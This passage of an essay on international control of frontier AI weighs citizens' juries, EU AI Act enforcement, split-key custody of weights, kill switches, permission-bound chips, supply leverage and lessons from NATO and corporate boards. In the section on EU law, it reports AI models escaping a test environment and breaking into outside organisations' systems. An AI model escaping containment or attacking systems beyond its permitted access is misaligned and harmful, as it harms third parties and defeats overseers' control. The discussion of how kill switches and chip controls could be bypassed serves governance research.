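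Rival teams may still leave out the same thing, so the members need the right to call their own witnesses. In 2016 South Australia held a citizens' jury of more than 300 people on whether to store other countries' nuclear waste. The jury started from the report of a government-appointed commission that had recommended pursuing the idea, but that briefing did not decide the outcome. The jurors helped choose their witnesses, and about two thirds rejected the plan under any circumstances, many because they did not trust the government to carry it out.

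Some of the best witnesses on a frontier model would be the developer's own staff, but they have usually promised to keep the company's secrets, so an engineer called by a jury might say nothing useful. The company could agree in advance to let its staff answer the trusted intermediary's questions in private. The intermediary could then tell the jury whether the answers changed the intermediary's conclusion.

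Publishing source notes is the easiest remedy. Each claim would have a note giving its source, and if the evidence is secret, the note would also list the people who had read it. Few citizens would check the notes, but journalists and rival experts would, and writers who expect this are likely to be more careful. The UN panel already cites its sources, with more than 380 references. A company's risk report is harder to check this way because so many of its sources are internal.

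Organisers could also measure the steering directly by dividing the participants at random, giving each half a different team's briefing, and comparing the votes. In a forum the size of Meta's first one, with about 770 people in each half, a gap of more than 5 percentage points would rarely arise by chance. In an assembly of 100, that threshold rises to about 20 points, so organisers should test a briefing on a large online sample before giving it to a small assembly. If the two halves vote very differently, the organisers should publish both results and have the teams rewrite the briefing before anyone treats the vote as binding.

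## Making shared decisions binding without handing over the model

Suppose several dozen states vote against a new model, and the developer opens it to customers the next morning with its host state's approval. The voters had a good briefing and an honest intermediary, but neither lets them enforce the vote. To make it binding, they need a way to stop the deployment or make it expensive without holding the weights, because giving them the weights would spread the dangerous capabilities.

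States could regulate who sells in their markets, share the key that unlocks the weights, control the computers that run the model, or withhold supplies that developers need. A determined developer or host state could get round any of these, and in some cases the voters might never find out.

### Law over a market

A company that wants European customers has to follow European law wherever it has its offices. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the office can use one after another:

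- It can demand documents, such as test reports and summaries of training data.
- If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code.
- It can require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, above €9 billion.

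Lawyers disagree about how strong the third power is. The Act's wording, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. But the Commission has no way to switch off a server in California, so if a developer refuses, the Commission's main response is a fine. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models and that fines are its strongest power, which is closer to being right in practice than under the Act's wording.

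A developer might decide to pay the fine. If its sales rose from €10 billion last year to €40 billion this year, the maximum fine would be €300 million, less than three days of this year's sales. Because the Act bases the fine on the previous year's turnover, the fastest-growing companies face the lightest penalty relative to their current income. Losing the European market would cost much more, but the developer could also choose to leave Europe and carry on elsewhere. Voters would easily notice either response, but they would have more trouble noticing a developer that prolonged its talks with the Commission for a year.

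The European Commission calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when dialogue fails. The closest precedent Christoph gives is the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a year is long enough for people to be able to download an equally capable open model. Christoph also thinks the AI Office has too few staff, and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

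The Commission also couldn't simply enforce other countries' votes. It may ask for measures to make a developer comply with the Act, or to reduce a serious risk to the Union that its own evaluation has found. A "no" vote from Barbados and forty other states meets neither condition. The Act's provision for commitments is more promising, because it lets the Commission make a developer's offer to take steps against a risk legally binding. A developer could in principle offer to keep a model within limits set by an international panel, and the EU would then be enforcing the developer's own promise. Nobody has tried this, and it would depend on the developer making the offer.

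### Whether European law covers testing

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. By early September the Commission had requested information from more than 30 AI companies, and another incident had emerged in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website.

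*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. It then sent formal requests, which covered whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal investigations in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

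The companies' best defence is probably that the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the companies meant their tests to be contained. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". If the exemption does cover such escapes, he wants the Act updated.

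Before any of these incidents, Pistillo (2025) argued in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the exemption ends when a company starts to use a model for its own work, even if no customer ever sees it. A model that engineers are still testing would be exempt, but one that already writes their code might not be. This distinction could decide the OpenAI case. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. If OpenAI's staff were already relying on that model, Pistillo's argument would strengthen the case that the Act applies to it.

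The Act might still not cover an American company that uses its model only in America, because one of the definitions Pistillo relies on refers to a company's own use "in the Union". He suggests that it could be enough for European staff to use the model or its output. The law firm Weil is more cautious, advising in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that the Act generally doesn't cover a model used only internally, unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. A break-in could well affect people's rights, although the drafters probably had things like hiring decisions in mind.

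A separate exemption covers models built and used solely for scientific research. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a definition from EU chemicals law, which describes it as small-scale work under controlled conditions. A model that broke into other companies' systems was clearly not under controlled conditions. But Pistillo doubts that scale is a good test, because CERN's particle accelerator is enormous and is still used for scientific research.

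The Commission may not need to win this argument. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If a company later sells a model covered by the Act, the Commission can ask whether the company assessed it properly during development, but it can't use this route for a model that the company never sells.

If the exemption is broad, European law can support states' votes on deployment, but their votes on starting a training run or on a company's private use of a model would have no legal force in Europe. Outsiders also might not hear about the next escape. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack but may not require companies to report future ones.

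### Splitting the key to the weights

Split-key custody prevents a developer from running a model until enough key-holders agree, whereas a fine comes only after the developer has acted. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" proposal would encrypt the weights and split the key among the nine founding members, so that any six together could unlock the weights.

The mathematics is simple and very secure. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method, called secret sharing, in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Someone picks a line that starts at 7, such as 7 + 3*x*, and gives each holder one point on it:

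| Holder | *x* | Share (7 + 3*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 |
| C | 3 | 16 |

A and B can see that the line rises by 3 at each step. They go back one step from 10 and get 7. A and C see a rise of 6 over two steps, which is again 3 per step, and also get 7.

A alone knows only that the line passes through 10 when *x* is 1. A can't tell whether the line started at 4 and rose by 6 or started at 9 and rose by 1. In ordinary arithmetic, A might still learn a little. If A knew that the line rose, for example, the secret would have to be below 10. Real systems prevent this by choosing the slope at random and using arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Every possible secret is then equally likely, so A's share reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power A has.

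To require six holders instead of two, the dealer uses a curve that takes six points to determine. The weights themselves are far too large to handle conveniently this way, so the project would encrypt them with an ordinary key, a short string of digits, and split that key into shares.

This suits the problem well because a key-holder can refuse to unlock a model without learning anything about how it works, and a share costs almost nothing to store. Barbados could hold one as easily as Germany, though MacAskill's plan gives shares only to founders. If three of the nine founders lost their shares, the other six could still unlock the weights. If a fourth share were lost, the weights would stay locked permanently, so each founder would need a backup, which would give thieves another copy to steal.

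The US has a veto under the plan's voting rule, but any six founders could use the key to unlock the weights, including six US allies acting against its wishes. They would also need the encrypted file and enough computers, and the plan puts half the computers outside the US. The US would presumably ask for a second lock that only it could open.

The main weakness of encrypting a model's weights is that a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the computer may then be able to copy them. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a decrypted copy can run the model without the key-holders' approval, so the key-holders may lose control of it the first time they agree to unlock it.

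The developer could save a copy of the weights even earlier, before anyone split the key, because it needs them unlocked while training changes them. Custody of a finished model would therefore do little against a dishonest contractor unless the founders had also watched the training.

Copying the model doesn't damage the original, so the key-holders might not notice it. A whistleblower would probably help them most, but they could also look for indirect signs, such as computers in the host state using more power than the approved work explains, or a service whose answers closely resemble those of the locked model.

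One remedy is to release the key only to a secure enclave, as in the Gemini pilot, although that pilot did not cover frontier-sized models. The founders would then have to trust the chip maker instead of the computer's owner. Cryptographers can also compute with a secret that stays split throughout, but this takes far more processing than running the model normally. MacAskill sensibly includes split keys only "if technically feasible".

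### Kill switches

If someone may have copied the weights, states can try to control the computers instead. The same plan would spread the project's data centres across the founding countries, with half the computing power in the US, and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. According to Forethought, this is meant to guard against the US taking full control of the data centres once it had AGI.

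The plan doesn't specify what the switch would do. It could cut the electricity, disconnect the network or erase the keys that the machines use to decrypt the weights. Erasing the keys is probably best, because someone can reconnect a cable but can't easily guess a key. If the founders still hold their shares of the keys, they can restore the model later.

The country where a data centre stands has the best chance of defeating the switch. Its soldiers or engineers could enter the building and bypass whatever connects the switch to the machines. A government preparing to do this would have good reason to make the switch appear to work until it was ready. The founders should therefore run unannounced tests, using the switch to shut down part of a data centre and checking that the machines there stop. If the host kept postponing these tests, that would be a warning sign that it might be preparing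 to bypass the switch.

A more robust design would require the founders' permission to keep the machines running, instead of an order to stop them. Each permission would last, say, a week, and the machines would shut down unless the founders sent another. The host could then not keep them running by blocking the founders' messages. It would have to forge a permission or modify the machines, and both are harder than cutting a cable. However, a network failure could also shut the machines down when nobody wanted that.

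None of this affects a data centre outside the project. If the US had a copy of the model and enough computers elsewhere, it could keep running the model even after the founders switched off every official machine.

### Chips that need several countries' permission

Building the permission into the chips would deal with part of that problem, because the rules would apply wherever the chips were. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) recommends such controls, including FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a 2025 proposal. In that design, a separate processor sits beside the AI chip, monitors its activity and enforces a set of rules. A sealed casing protects both from tampering, and authorised parties can update the rules.

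Here is how it might work with nine founders:

1. The factory builds in a rule that the chip may not take part in a training run above 10^27 operations without a licence.
2. A developer applies for a licence for a particular run.
3. Each founder that approves adds a digital signature.
4. The chips check the signatures and start only if there are at least six.
5. The licence expires after a month, and the founders decide whether to renew it.

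The founders could change the limit in the same way, with six signatures on a new rule. Threshold signatures, a close relative of secret sharing, let six holders sign together without assembling the whole signing key in one place. This avoids the worst weakness of split-key custody, which is that holders have to give the computer's owner a secret that can be copied and reused.

Gomes also describes chips that could log training runs, limit computation for software that hasn't been authenticated, or check their own location so that a smuggled chip would stop working abroad. Under a 2025 proposal, chips would allow only one running instance of a model, which would make a secret second copy harder to use.

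Chips can already prove which software they are running, as they did in the Gemini pilot, but chips whose rules several governments change together are still a proposal. Gomes lists older hardware and the difficulty of checking very large numbers of chips among the problems to be solved first.

Older hardware is a serious problem because it can't enforce the rules. Gomes cites a 2025 estimate that about three quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters was in the US and about 15% in China. The owners of those chips will keep control of them until the chips wear out or become too slow to matter. If rule-bound chips went on sale tomorrow, a developer with a large stock of ordinary ones could ignore the rules for years, and would have a reason to stock up before the rules took effect.

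The chip's designer and manufacturer could also defeat the scheme by hiding a way round the rules. The leading designers are American, and a hidden flaw in the design might leave no sign, so allies would want to inspect the design and cut open a random sample of finished chips. Tampering by an owner should be easier to detect, because breaking into the casing should leave visible damage, and chips missing from the inventory would also suggest tampering.

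Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, favours these controls partly because they could make open models safer. If the chips enforce the rules, more people can have the weights, which would suit governments that want the technology as well as a vote. But the controls would give a great deal of power to whoever signs the rules. Six governments with the power to stop a dangerous training run could also use it to shut down a newspaper's computers. Gomes acknowledges the risk to civil liberties.

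### Withholding chips and chip-making machines

Some countries already have leverage over the US that needs no new technology. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan, South Korea and Germany supply other things that chip makers cannot easily replace. Forethought suggests that these countries could threaten to withhold chips or machines from the US, or to supply China instead, if the US insisted on developing AGI alone. They could also keep American AI products out of their markets or ban their citizens from working on American projects.

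Forethought mentions these threats as ways to get the US to join an international project. Using them to enforce a vote would be harder. An existing model runs on chips the developer already owns, so stopping the next shipment of lithography machines would affect only the next generation of models, or the one after. ASML could have an effect somewhat sooner by refusing to service machines it has already sold, but factories would probably keep most of them running for a while.

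Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, which gives it more immediate leverage over American developers than any other country has. But MacAskill's plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, so Taiwan would have no founder's vote to enforce. Because Taiwan also relies on American military support, it seems very unlikely to cut off the US chip supply over a disputed deployment.

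Washington could retaliate too. ASML's machines contain American parts, and the US designs most of the chips that its allies need for their own data centres. A threat to cut off supplies is most believable when the issue is important enough to justify the damage to both sides, such as one country taking sole control of AGI, and few people would believe it in a smaller dispute, such as one over a chatbot's weak biology filter.

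Experience with export controls on China also shows how buyers get around restrictions. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, useful to a small laboratory but far too few for a frontier developer. Buyers can also rent restricted chips through the cloud or use larger numbers of weaker ones. In January 2025, despite the controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it described as close to the best closed models.

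Inspectors could detect some of this through shipping records and by counting the chips in known data centres. Stockpiling would show up earlier. If companies in the host state suddenly ordered two years' worth of chips before a vote, the other states could reasonably conclude that the host state did not intend to be bound by the result.

### How the methods compare

In this table, a "yes" means the developer gets permission it would not otherwise have. None of these methods can force a developer to release a model it would rather keep private.

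| Method | Speed | Can the holders reverse it? | What they learn about the model | "No" or "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law over a market | Months or longer | Yes, if the developer is willing to return | Documents, test results and possibly source code | Mostly "no"; a "yes" with conditions for that market |
| Split keys | As fast as enough holders respond | They can reverse a refusal, but not an unlocking if someone has copied the weights | Nothing | Both |
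| Kill switch | Seconds to hours | Yes, though unfinished work may be lost | Nothing | "No" only |
| Rule-bound chips | At once for a new run; at the next renewal for one under way | Yes, by signing new rules | How much computation is running, and perhaps which software | Both |
| Supplies | Months to years | Partly, since buyers may have found other suppliers | Nothing | "No"; a "yes" only as part of a bargain |

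Market law is the only method on the list that outsiders can use today against a particular model, and it also gives them the most information. The Commission needs that information because it has to justify its decisions in court, whereas a founder with a key share can refuse without having to give a good reason.

The methods that reveal nothing therefore depend heavily on key holders getting evidence from elsewhere. A Barbadian minister with a key share but no trustworthy briefing could block a model but wouldn't know whether to do so. The minister would also become a target for bribes and threats, since someone who already has five shares may need only one more.

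Combining methods covers some of the gaps. Split keys could control a model's first deployment and expiring licences could control its use in the months after, so a copied model would still need chips that would run it. European law could make it expensive to sell anything run on unlicensed chips. The US could probably still get around these controls if it were determined to, by using its existing chips, a saved copy of the model and its domestic market. But it would have to break several agreements openly, and its allies would have some warning.

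### Deadlock and accidental shutdown

All of these methods make it easier to block an action than to take one. That is useful while a dangerous model is awaiting approval, but less so once hospitals and power companies depend on a model and the developer needs permission to repair it. Suppose testers find a way past the safety filter, and the repaired version needs six founders' signatures, but four founders are in a trade dispute with the US and won't sign. The public either keeps the faulty version or loses the service, although no founder objects to the repair itself.

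A founder whose signature is needed can also ask for something unrelated in return for signing. The founders could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which changes need no vote. Repairs that only tighten the safeguards are good candidates, as long as the trusted intermediary confirms that they do nothing else. The founders should also decide what happens when a vote fails. A new model could stay locked, while one already approved could keep running for a fixed period with its most dangerous uses switched off.

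Accidental shutdown is the opposite problem, and it gets worse as more people can press the switch. Suppose each of nine founders has a 1% chance in any year of triggering a shutdown by mistake, and a 70% chance of responding in time to a real emergency. If they act independently, the results depend heavily on how many must agree:

| Founders needed to shut down | Chance of a mistaken shutdown in a year | Chance that the switch works in an emergency |
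|---|---|---|
| One | 8.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Two | At most 0.3% | Over 99.9% |
| Six | Almost zero | 73% |

Requiring two founders to agree prevents nearly all accidental shutdowns and barely reduces the chance that the switch works in an emergency. Using the six-founder rule for shutdowns would make the switch fail about one time in four. These figures are invented, and real founders would not act independently. A convincing false alarm could persuade several at once, and allies who share intelligence would tend to make the same mistake. Even so, the number needed for an emergency stop should clearly be lower than the number needed to unlock a model.

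It should also be harder to keep a model off than to turn it off. Two founders might be able to stop it for three days. It would then start again unless five of the nine voted to extend the stop. A mistaken stop would therefore last three days, which could still be serious. The June 2026 shutdown was a serious loss for defenders even though Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Stopping a model that hospitals had used for years would do much more harm, so organisations that rely on a model would need a fallback, perhaps an older version that the switch does not affect.

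Two founders could abuse the rule by stopping the model every three days. The agreement could suspend a founder's right to use the switch after, say, two stops that the others declined to extend. This would discourage frivolous use, but it might also make a founder hesitate to stop the model when the danger is real.

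## Testing whether a say is real or nominal

A Barbadian minister with a share of the key to a model's weights might sign whenever the developer recommends it, because nobody in the ministry can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The developer would then still make the decision.

### The case that outsiders can only ratify

Critics argue that almost any voter who cannot inspect the technology will end up ratifying a decision that somebody else has made. Such voters can't frame the options, because they don't know what else the developer could do. They also can't spot what a briefing leaves out or contradict the developer, who can meet any objection with a technical answer they can't check.

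*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes federal programmes in American cities that claimed to involve poor residents in planning. Mothers who answered surveys put small playgrounds at the top of their wish lists, but most didn't know what they could ask for. They might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Elsewhere, a neighbourhood council signed a proposal for a service centre costing $2 million a year. Members had no technical advisers of their own to help them with the small print, and they realised only after the centre opened that it would just refer people to the same old agencies across town.

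In Providence, Rhode Island, officials planned six playgrounds for a neighbourhood that was half black and half white, with four of them in the white half. Black representatives objected, and an official replied with a long explanation of land costs that most residents did not understand. They endorsed the plan, although federal observers could see that the same money would have paid for a fairer one.

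Arnstein sorted participation into eight rungs according to how much power citizens have over the result. The AI examples in the right-hand column are new.

| Rung | What citizens get | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on a committee that exists to win their support | A company lists foreign advisers on its website and never consults them |
| 2. Therapy | Activities meant to correct their attitudes | A workshop that teaches worried citizens to trust AI |
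| 3. Informing | Facts, with no way to respond | A published risk report |
| 4. Consultation | A hearing, with no promise to act on it | The UN's Global Dialogue |
| 5. Placation | A few seats, while others keep the right to decide | Two foreign members on a company's safety committee of nine |
| 6. Partnership | Power to negotiate and make trade-offs | The rule in "Intelsat for AGI" that lets four founders block a deployment |
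| 7. Delegated power | A majority of the seats | A release panel on which affected states outnumber the host state |
| 8. Citizen control | Full management | An affected public that runs the laboratory |

Arnstein calls the third, fourth and fifth rungs tokenism. The ladder measures power, so a state with a founder's vote would stand on the sixth rung. But the residents in Providence gained little from being elected representatives whom the official needed to persuade. A state can likewise hold a strong formal position and still behave like the committee on the bottom rung.

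Many governments therefore ask for technology and training as well as votes. The World Internet Conference argues that poorer countries bear much of the cost of complying with international AI rules but have hardly any influence on how those rules are made. By its figures, the Global North has 75% of the world's most powerful supercomputers and Africa has less than 1%. Relative to income, AI chips often cost African buyers 10 to 30 times as much as buyers in rich countries. The conference recommends special development funds, debt relief for countries that meet targets for building capacity, and long-term training instead of short aid projects. Contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, which sell computing abroad and so could gain from these measures.

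The demand combines help with judging AI and help with building it. A country might reasonably want help with building AI for its economy, but only help with judging it is clearly necessary for an informed vote.

### Ends for citizens, means for experts

The usual reply to the critics is that voters don't need to understand the technical details. They can decide what they want and how much danger they will accept, and experts can work out how to achieve it.

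The political scientist Robert Dahl considered a harder version of the problem in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture drawn from a book on controlling nuclear weapons. He examined guardianship, an idea he traced back to Plato, in which a small group rules because it has superior knowledge and can be trusted to pursue the public good. Dahl thought nuclear weapons provided about the strongest possible case for guardianship, since few subjects are so complex and none has such large consequences.

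Dahl rejected it because the decisions are also moral ones. Somebody has to decide whether any risk of nuclear war is acceptable, which targets are permissible, and when surrender would be better than fighting. He saw no reason to think weapons experts were especially good at such questions, and suspected their work might even dull their moral sense. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* adds that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because most of the people they could harm live elsewhere. Barbados could object to an American vote on an American AI model for the same reason.

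Dahl's argument supports letting citizens choose the ends, but it also makes their role harder to separate from the experts'. To judge whether a risk is acceptable, a person needs to know how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. The judgement also depends on the person's attitude to risk, since some people aim for the best result and others try to avoid the worst. An expert who declares a model "safe enough" is therefore judging values as well as facts, and has made part of the citizens' decision for them.

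This can happen even with a choice that looks purely statistical. Suppose testers want to know whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work. They give the model to 50 novices and withhold it from another 50. The model actually doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, but the testers see only their own results, which vary by chance. They have to decide how large a difference counts as a warning.

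| Chance of a false alarm the testers accept | Chance of missing the real doubling |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 60% |
| 20% | About 30% |

Many researchers would choose 5% out of habit. That protects the developer from a false alarm but leaves the public with a test that misses the danger more than half the time. A larger trial would reduce both errors, but it would cost more and take longer. A citizen who knows no biology could choose sensibly between the two rows if someone pointed out the choice, but it is usually buried in an appendix.

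So the reply works only if someone on the voters' side reads the technical work and looks for choices of this kind. It also doesn't account for voters sometimes knowing more than the experts about means. Arnstein reports that planners in Denver assumed residents who bought from expensive local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that those shops gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The two sides agreed to set up new credit institutions instead.

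### What NATO's allies got instead of the weapons

NATO ran the longest trial of giving countries a say over nuclear weapons they did not own. In the early 1960s the United States promoted a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that several allies would own and crew together. The United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles. West Germany wanted the force most, because a nuclear battle in Europe would probably have taken place on its soil and it had promised not to make nuclear weapons.

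The plan failed largely because of fears that it would spread the weapons. According to William Alberque's history for Ifri, a French research institute, the Soviet Union said it would treat any such force as a hostile act if it gave West Germany access. France opposed the plan too, and Britain proposed a rival fleet. In December 1964 President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing the allies to agree, and the following May his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed a committee on nuclear consultation.

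Ten countries joined the committee. It could make recommendations but not decisions, and the sensitive talks took place in a working group of five. The Netherlands insisted that one of the five be a smaller country, so the ministers drew lots, and Turkey won. McNamara told the allies how many weapons there were and how powerful they were, and American officials later explained how they chose targets. After three hours of the working group's first meeting, McNamara said he had learned more about his colleagues' views than in the previous five years.

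The State Department's intelligence bureau considered whether this could satisfy the Europeans. In *The Special Committee*, Hughes (1966) notes that West German officials had repeatedly said it could not. Their defence minister had told the allies that no country could rely entirely on others' decisions for its security. Hughes still concluded that a permanent committee "may well suffice", because Europeans were less afraid of war than before, Bonn was pressing less hard for shared ownership, and a seat in NATO's only inner circle would bring prestige.

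Most of these are reasons West Germany might stop complaining, not reasons it would have influence. Arnstein would probably have put the arrangement on the fifth rung. Hughes was also writing for a government that was promoting the committee. But he made one argument about influence, that Europeans could expect a say over where and when nuclear weapons were used if the alliance devised procedures for timely consultation in an emergency.

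### Influence over plans, but not over use

The allies made the committee permanent in December 1966, and its inner group became the Nuclear Planning Group, which did influence plans. *The Case for Nuclear Consultation with NATO* (Lutsch, 2016) describes how the allies negotiated guidelines in 1969 for the first use of nuclear weapons. Britain and West Germany later pushed a reluctant American government to put new missiles in Europe, ahead of a major decision in 1979. Lutsch is arguing for more consultation, so he has reason to choose successes, but the missile decision is hard to explain if the allies only ratified what Washington wanted.

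The allies had much less power over the use of nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Michaels traces this history in *No Annihilation Without Representation* (2022). In 1962 the allies agreed that consultation would depend on the type of attack, with very little expected after a Soviet nuclear strike. In 1968 they agreed to give "special weight" to the countries most affected, such as the one on whose soil the weapons would explode. The country that owned the weapon still made the final decision. Donald Rumsfeld, then American ambassador to NATO, said in 1974 that consultation did not even aim to produce a collective view. The Nuclear Planning Group dealt with peacetime policy and had no substantive part in a wartime decision.

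NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, an official description updated in May 2026, describes allies as keeping political control of nuclear deterrence "at all times and under all circumstances". The Cold War records don't support so strong a claim.

The procedure stayed vague on purpose. In 1968, NATO's secretary general sent members a questionnaire about who would decide and how. Every ally in the planning group replied except the United States, which deliberately left it unanswered. Michaels gives several reasons for the vagueness:

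- A veto for each ally might have persuaded the Soviet Union that NATO would never agree to fire, which would have weakened deterrence.
- A fixed procedure would have given an enemy something to attack, because destroying one channel of consultation could have paralysed the decision.
- A detailed debate would have exposed disagreements among the allies.
- Some allies did not want the responsibility. Danish officials worried in the 1950s that voters would press them to refuse if the public knew that Denmark had influence.

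West Germany had mixed feelings too. It wanted to be consulted, but a slow decision could have left more of the country in ruins, so it saw advantages in leaving the decision to Washington.

Most of this doesn't carry over to the release of an AI model. Nobody has to decide within minutes, and no enemy has to believe that the release will happen. A host state that wants to consult the others on a release only "if time permits" should have to explain why it is in a hurry. The need for speed is a better excuse for not consulting them in an emergency shutdown. The wish to hide disagreements carries over completely, because governments find vague agreements easier to sign.

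NATO's exercises didn't show what would have happened in a war. Junior officials and soldiers often stood in for the political leaders who would have had to decide. In 1968, according to one participant, staff officers practised writing requests that made the battle look desperate enough for leaders to approve nuclear weapons. The allies would therefore have judged a request on evidence chosen to win their approval, and those voting on an AI model might have to do the same.

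The allies with more control had it because American nuclear weapons were based on their territory. Britain had an understanding that the president and prime minister would decide together before American forces used nuclear weapons from British bases. Italy demanded the right to authorise the use of any nuclear weapon based there, and the Americans gave in. When cruise missiles arrived in the 1980s, crews were supposed to move them out of their bases before firing, which required local cooperation and so gave the host country an informal veto. Majnemer (2025) estimates that the United States still keeps about 100 nuclear bombs in five allied countries. A country that hosted a data centre running a frontier model might have similar leverage, but a country without one, such as Barbados, would not.

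Building their own weapons gave Britain and France the nuclear role they wanted, which is the critics' best evidence from this period, but it gave neither country control over American weapons. After France left NATO's military command in 1966, it took no part in the alliance's nuclear planning. It also became another government that West Germany had to worry about. In 1974, France deployed short-range missiles that would probably have landed on German soil, and West Germany spent more than a decade seeking a promise of consultation. Likewise, a Barbadian frontier model would make Barbados less dependent on American companies, but it wouldn't stop those companies from releasing their own models, and Barbados's neighbours would then want a say over the Barbadian one.

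### Two boards with power and poor information

NATO's allies had good information and little power over use. Two boards in the technology industry had the opposite problem.

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on whether a post stays up. In 2021 the company, then called Facebook, asked the board to review its suspension of Donald Trump. The board sent 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven and part of two others. Facebook disclosed "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before moderators removed them, only after the board asked whether Trump's account had gone through ordinary moderation. The board recommended that Facebook explain cross-check publicly, and Facebook replied that it applied to "a small number of decisions".

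That September, The Wall Street Journal reported from leaked documents that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The board complained publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and the company asked it for a formal opinion on the system. The board delivered one in December 2022, with 32 recommendations, and Meta agreed to adopt 26 of them wholly or partly. So the board changed the system, but it had learned its scale from a journalist, and the board's policy advice did not bind the company.

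OpenAI's board had greater power. Until November 2023, a non-profit board of six people controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that the board hadn't known in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 and had learned of it from Twitter. She also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

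In the autumn of 2023 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave some of his fellow directors a long file of complaints. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm's review in 2024 found that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, and the new chair rejected Toner's criticisms.

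Whoever was right, the case suggests that technical knowledge is not enough to give a board a real say. The board included some of the most expert people in the field, but it said it lacked facts that any director could have understood, such as a launch date and whether a committee had given its approval. It also had no effective step between asking a question and removing the chief executive, and removal was too damaging.

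### Five questions for an outsider

These cases suggest five questions that an outsider can ask about any body that claims to have a say. The table applies them to the planning group during the Cold War and to the two boards.

| Question | NATO's planning group | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI's board in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has it ever changed or blocked a decision? | Yes, on plans; it had no part in decisions on use | Yes, on individual posts | Yes, for five days |
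| Can it ask its own questions? | Yes | Yes, but the company left some unanswered | Yes, but directors doubted the answers |
| Does it have advisers of its own? | Yes, in the members' defence ministries | Yes, its own staff and outside experts | Some directors were experts |
| Does it get the information in time? | For planning, yes | Not on cross-check | Not on ChatGPT |
| Can it refuse at bearable cost? | On plans, yes, since members had to agree | Yes, on posts | No |

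A body can do well on four questions and fail because of the fifth, so adding up the answers would be a mistake. The answers also have to concern the decision at stake. The planning group, for example, would pass the test for decisions about plans but fail it for decisions about use.

An outsider should ask for evidence, since nearly every organisation will claim to pass. *Who Can Say No?* suggests counting the decisions that changed after a challenge, and asking whether anyone has used or tested the power to stop. A body that has never blocked anything isn't necessarily weak, because a developer may drop a bad plan when it expects a refusal. In that case, an earlier draft should show the change.

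A power that has never been used may also be nominal. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Smaller powers help because a body can use them often. A supervisor who can demand an answer within a week, and then delay one feature, is less likely to face the choice that OpenAI's directors faced.

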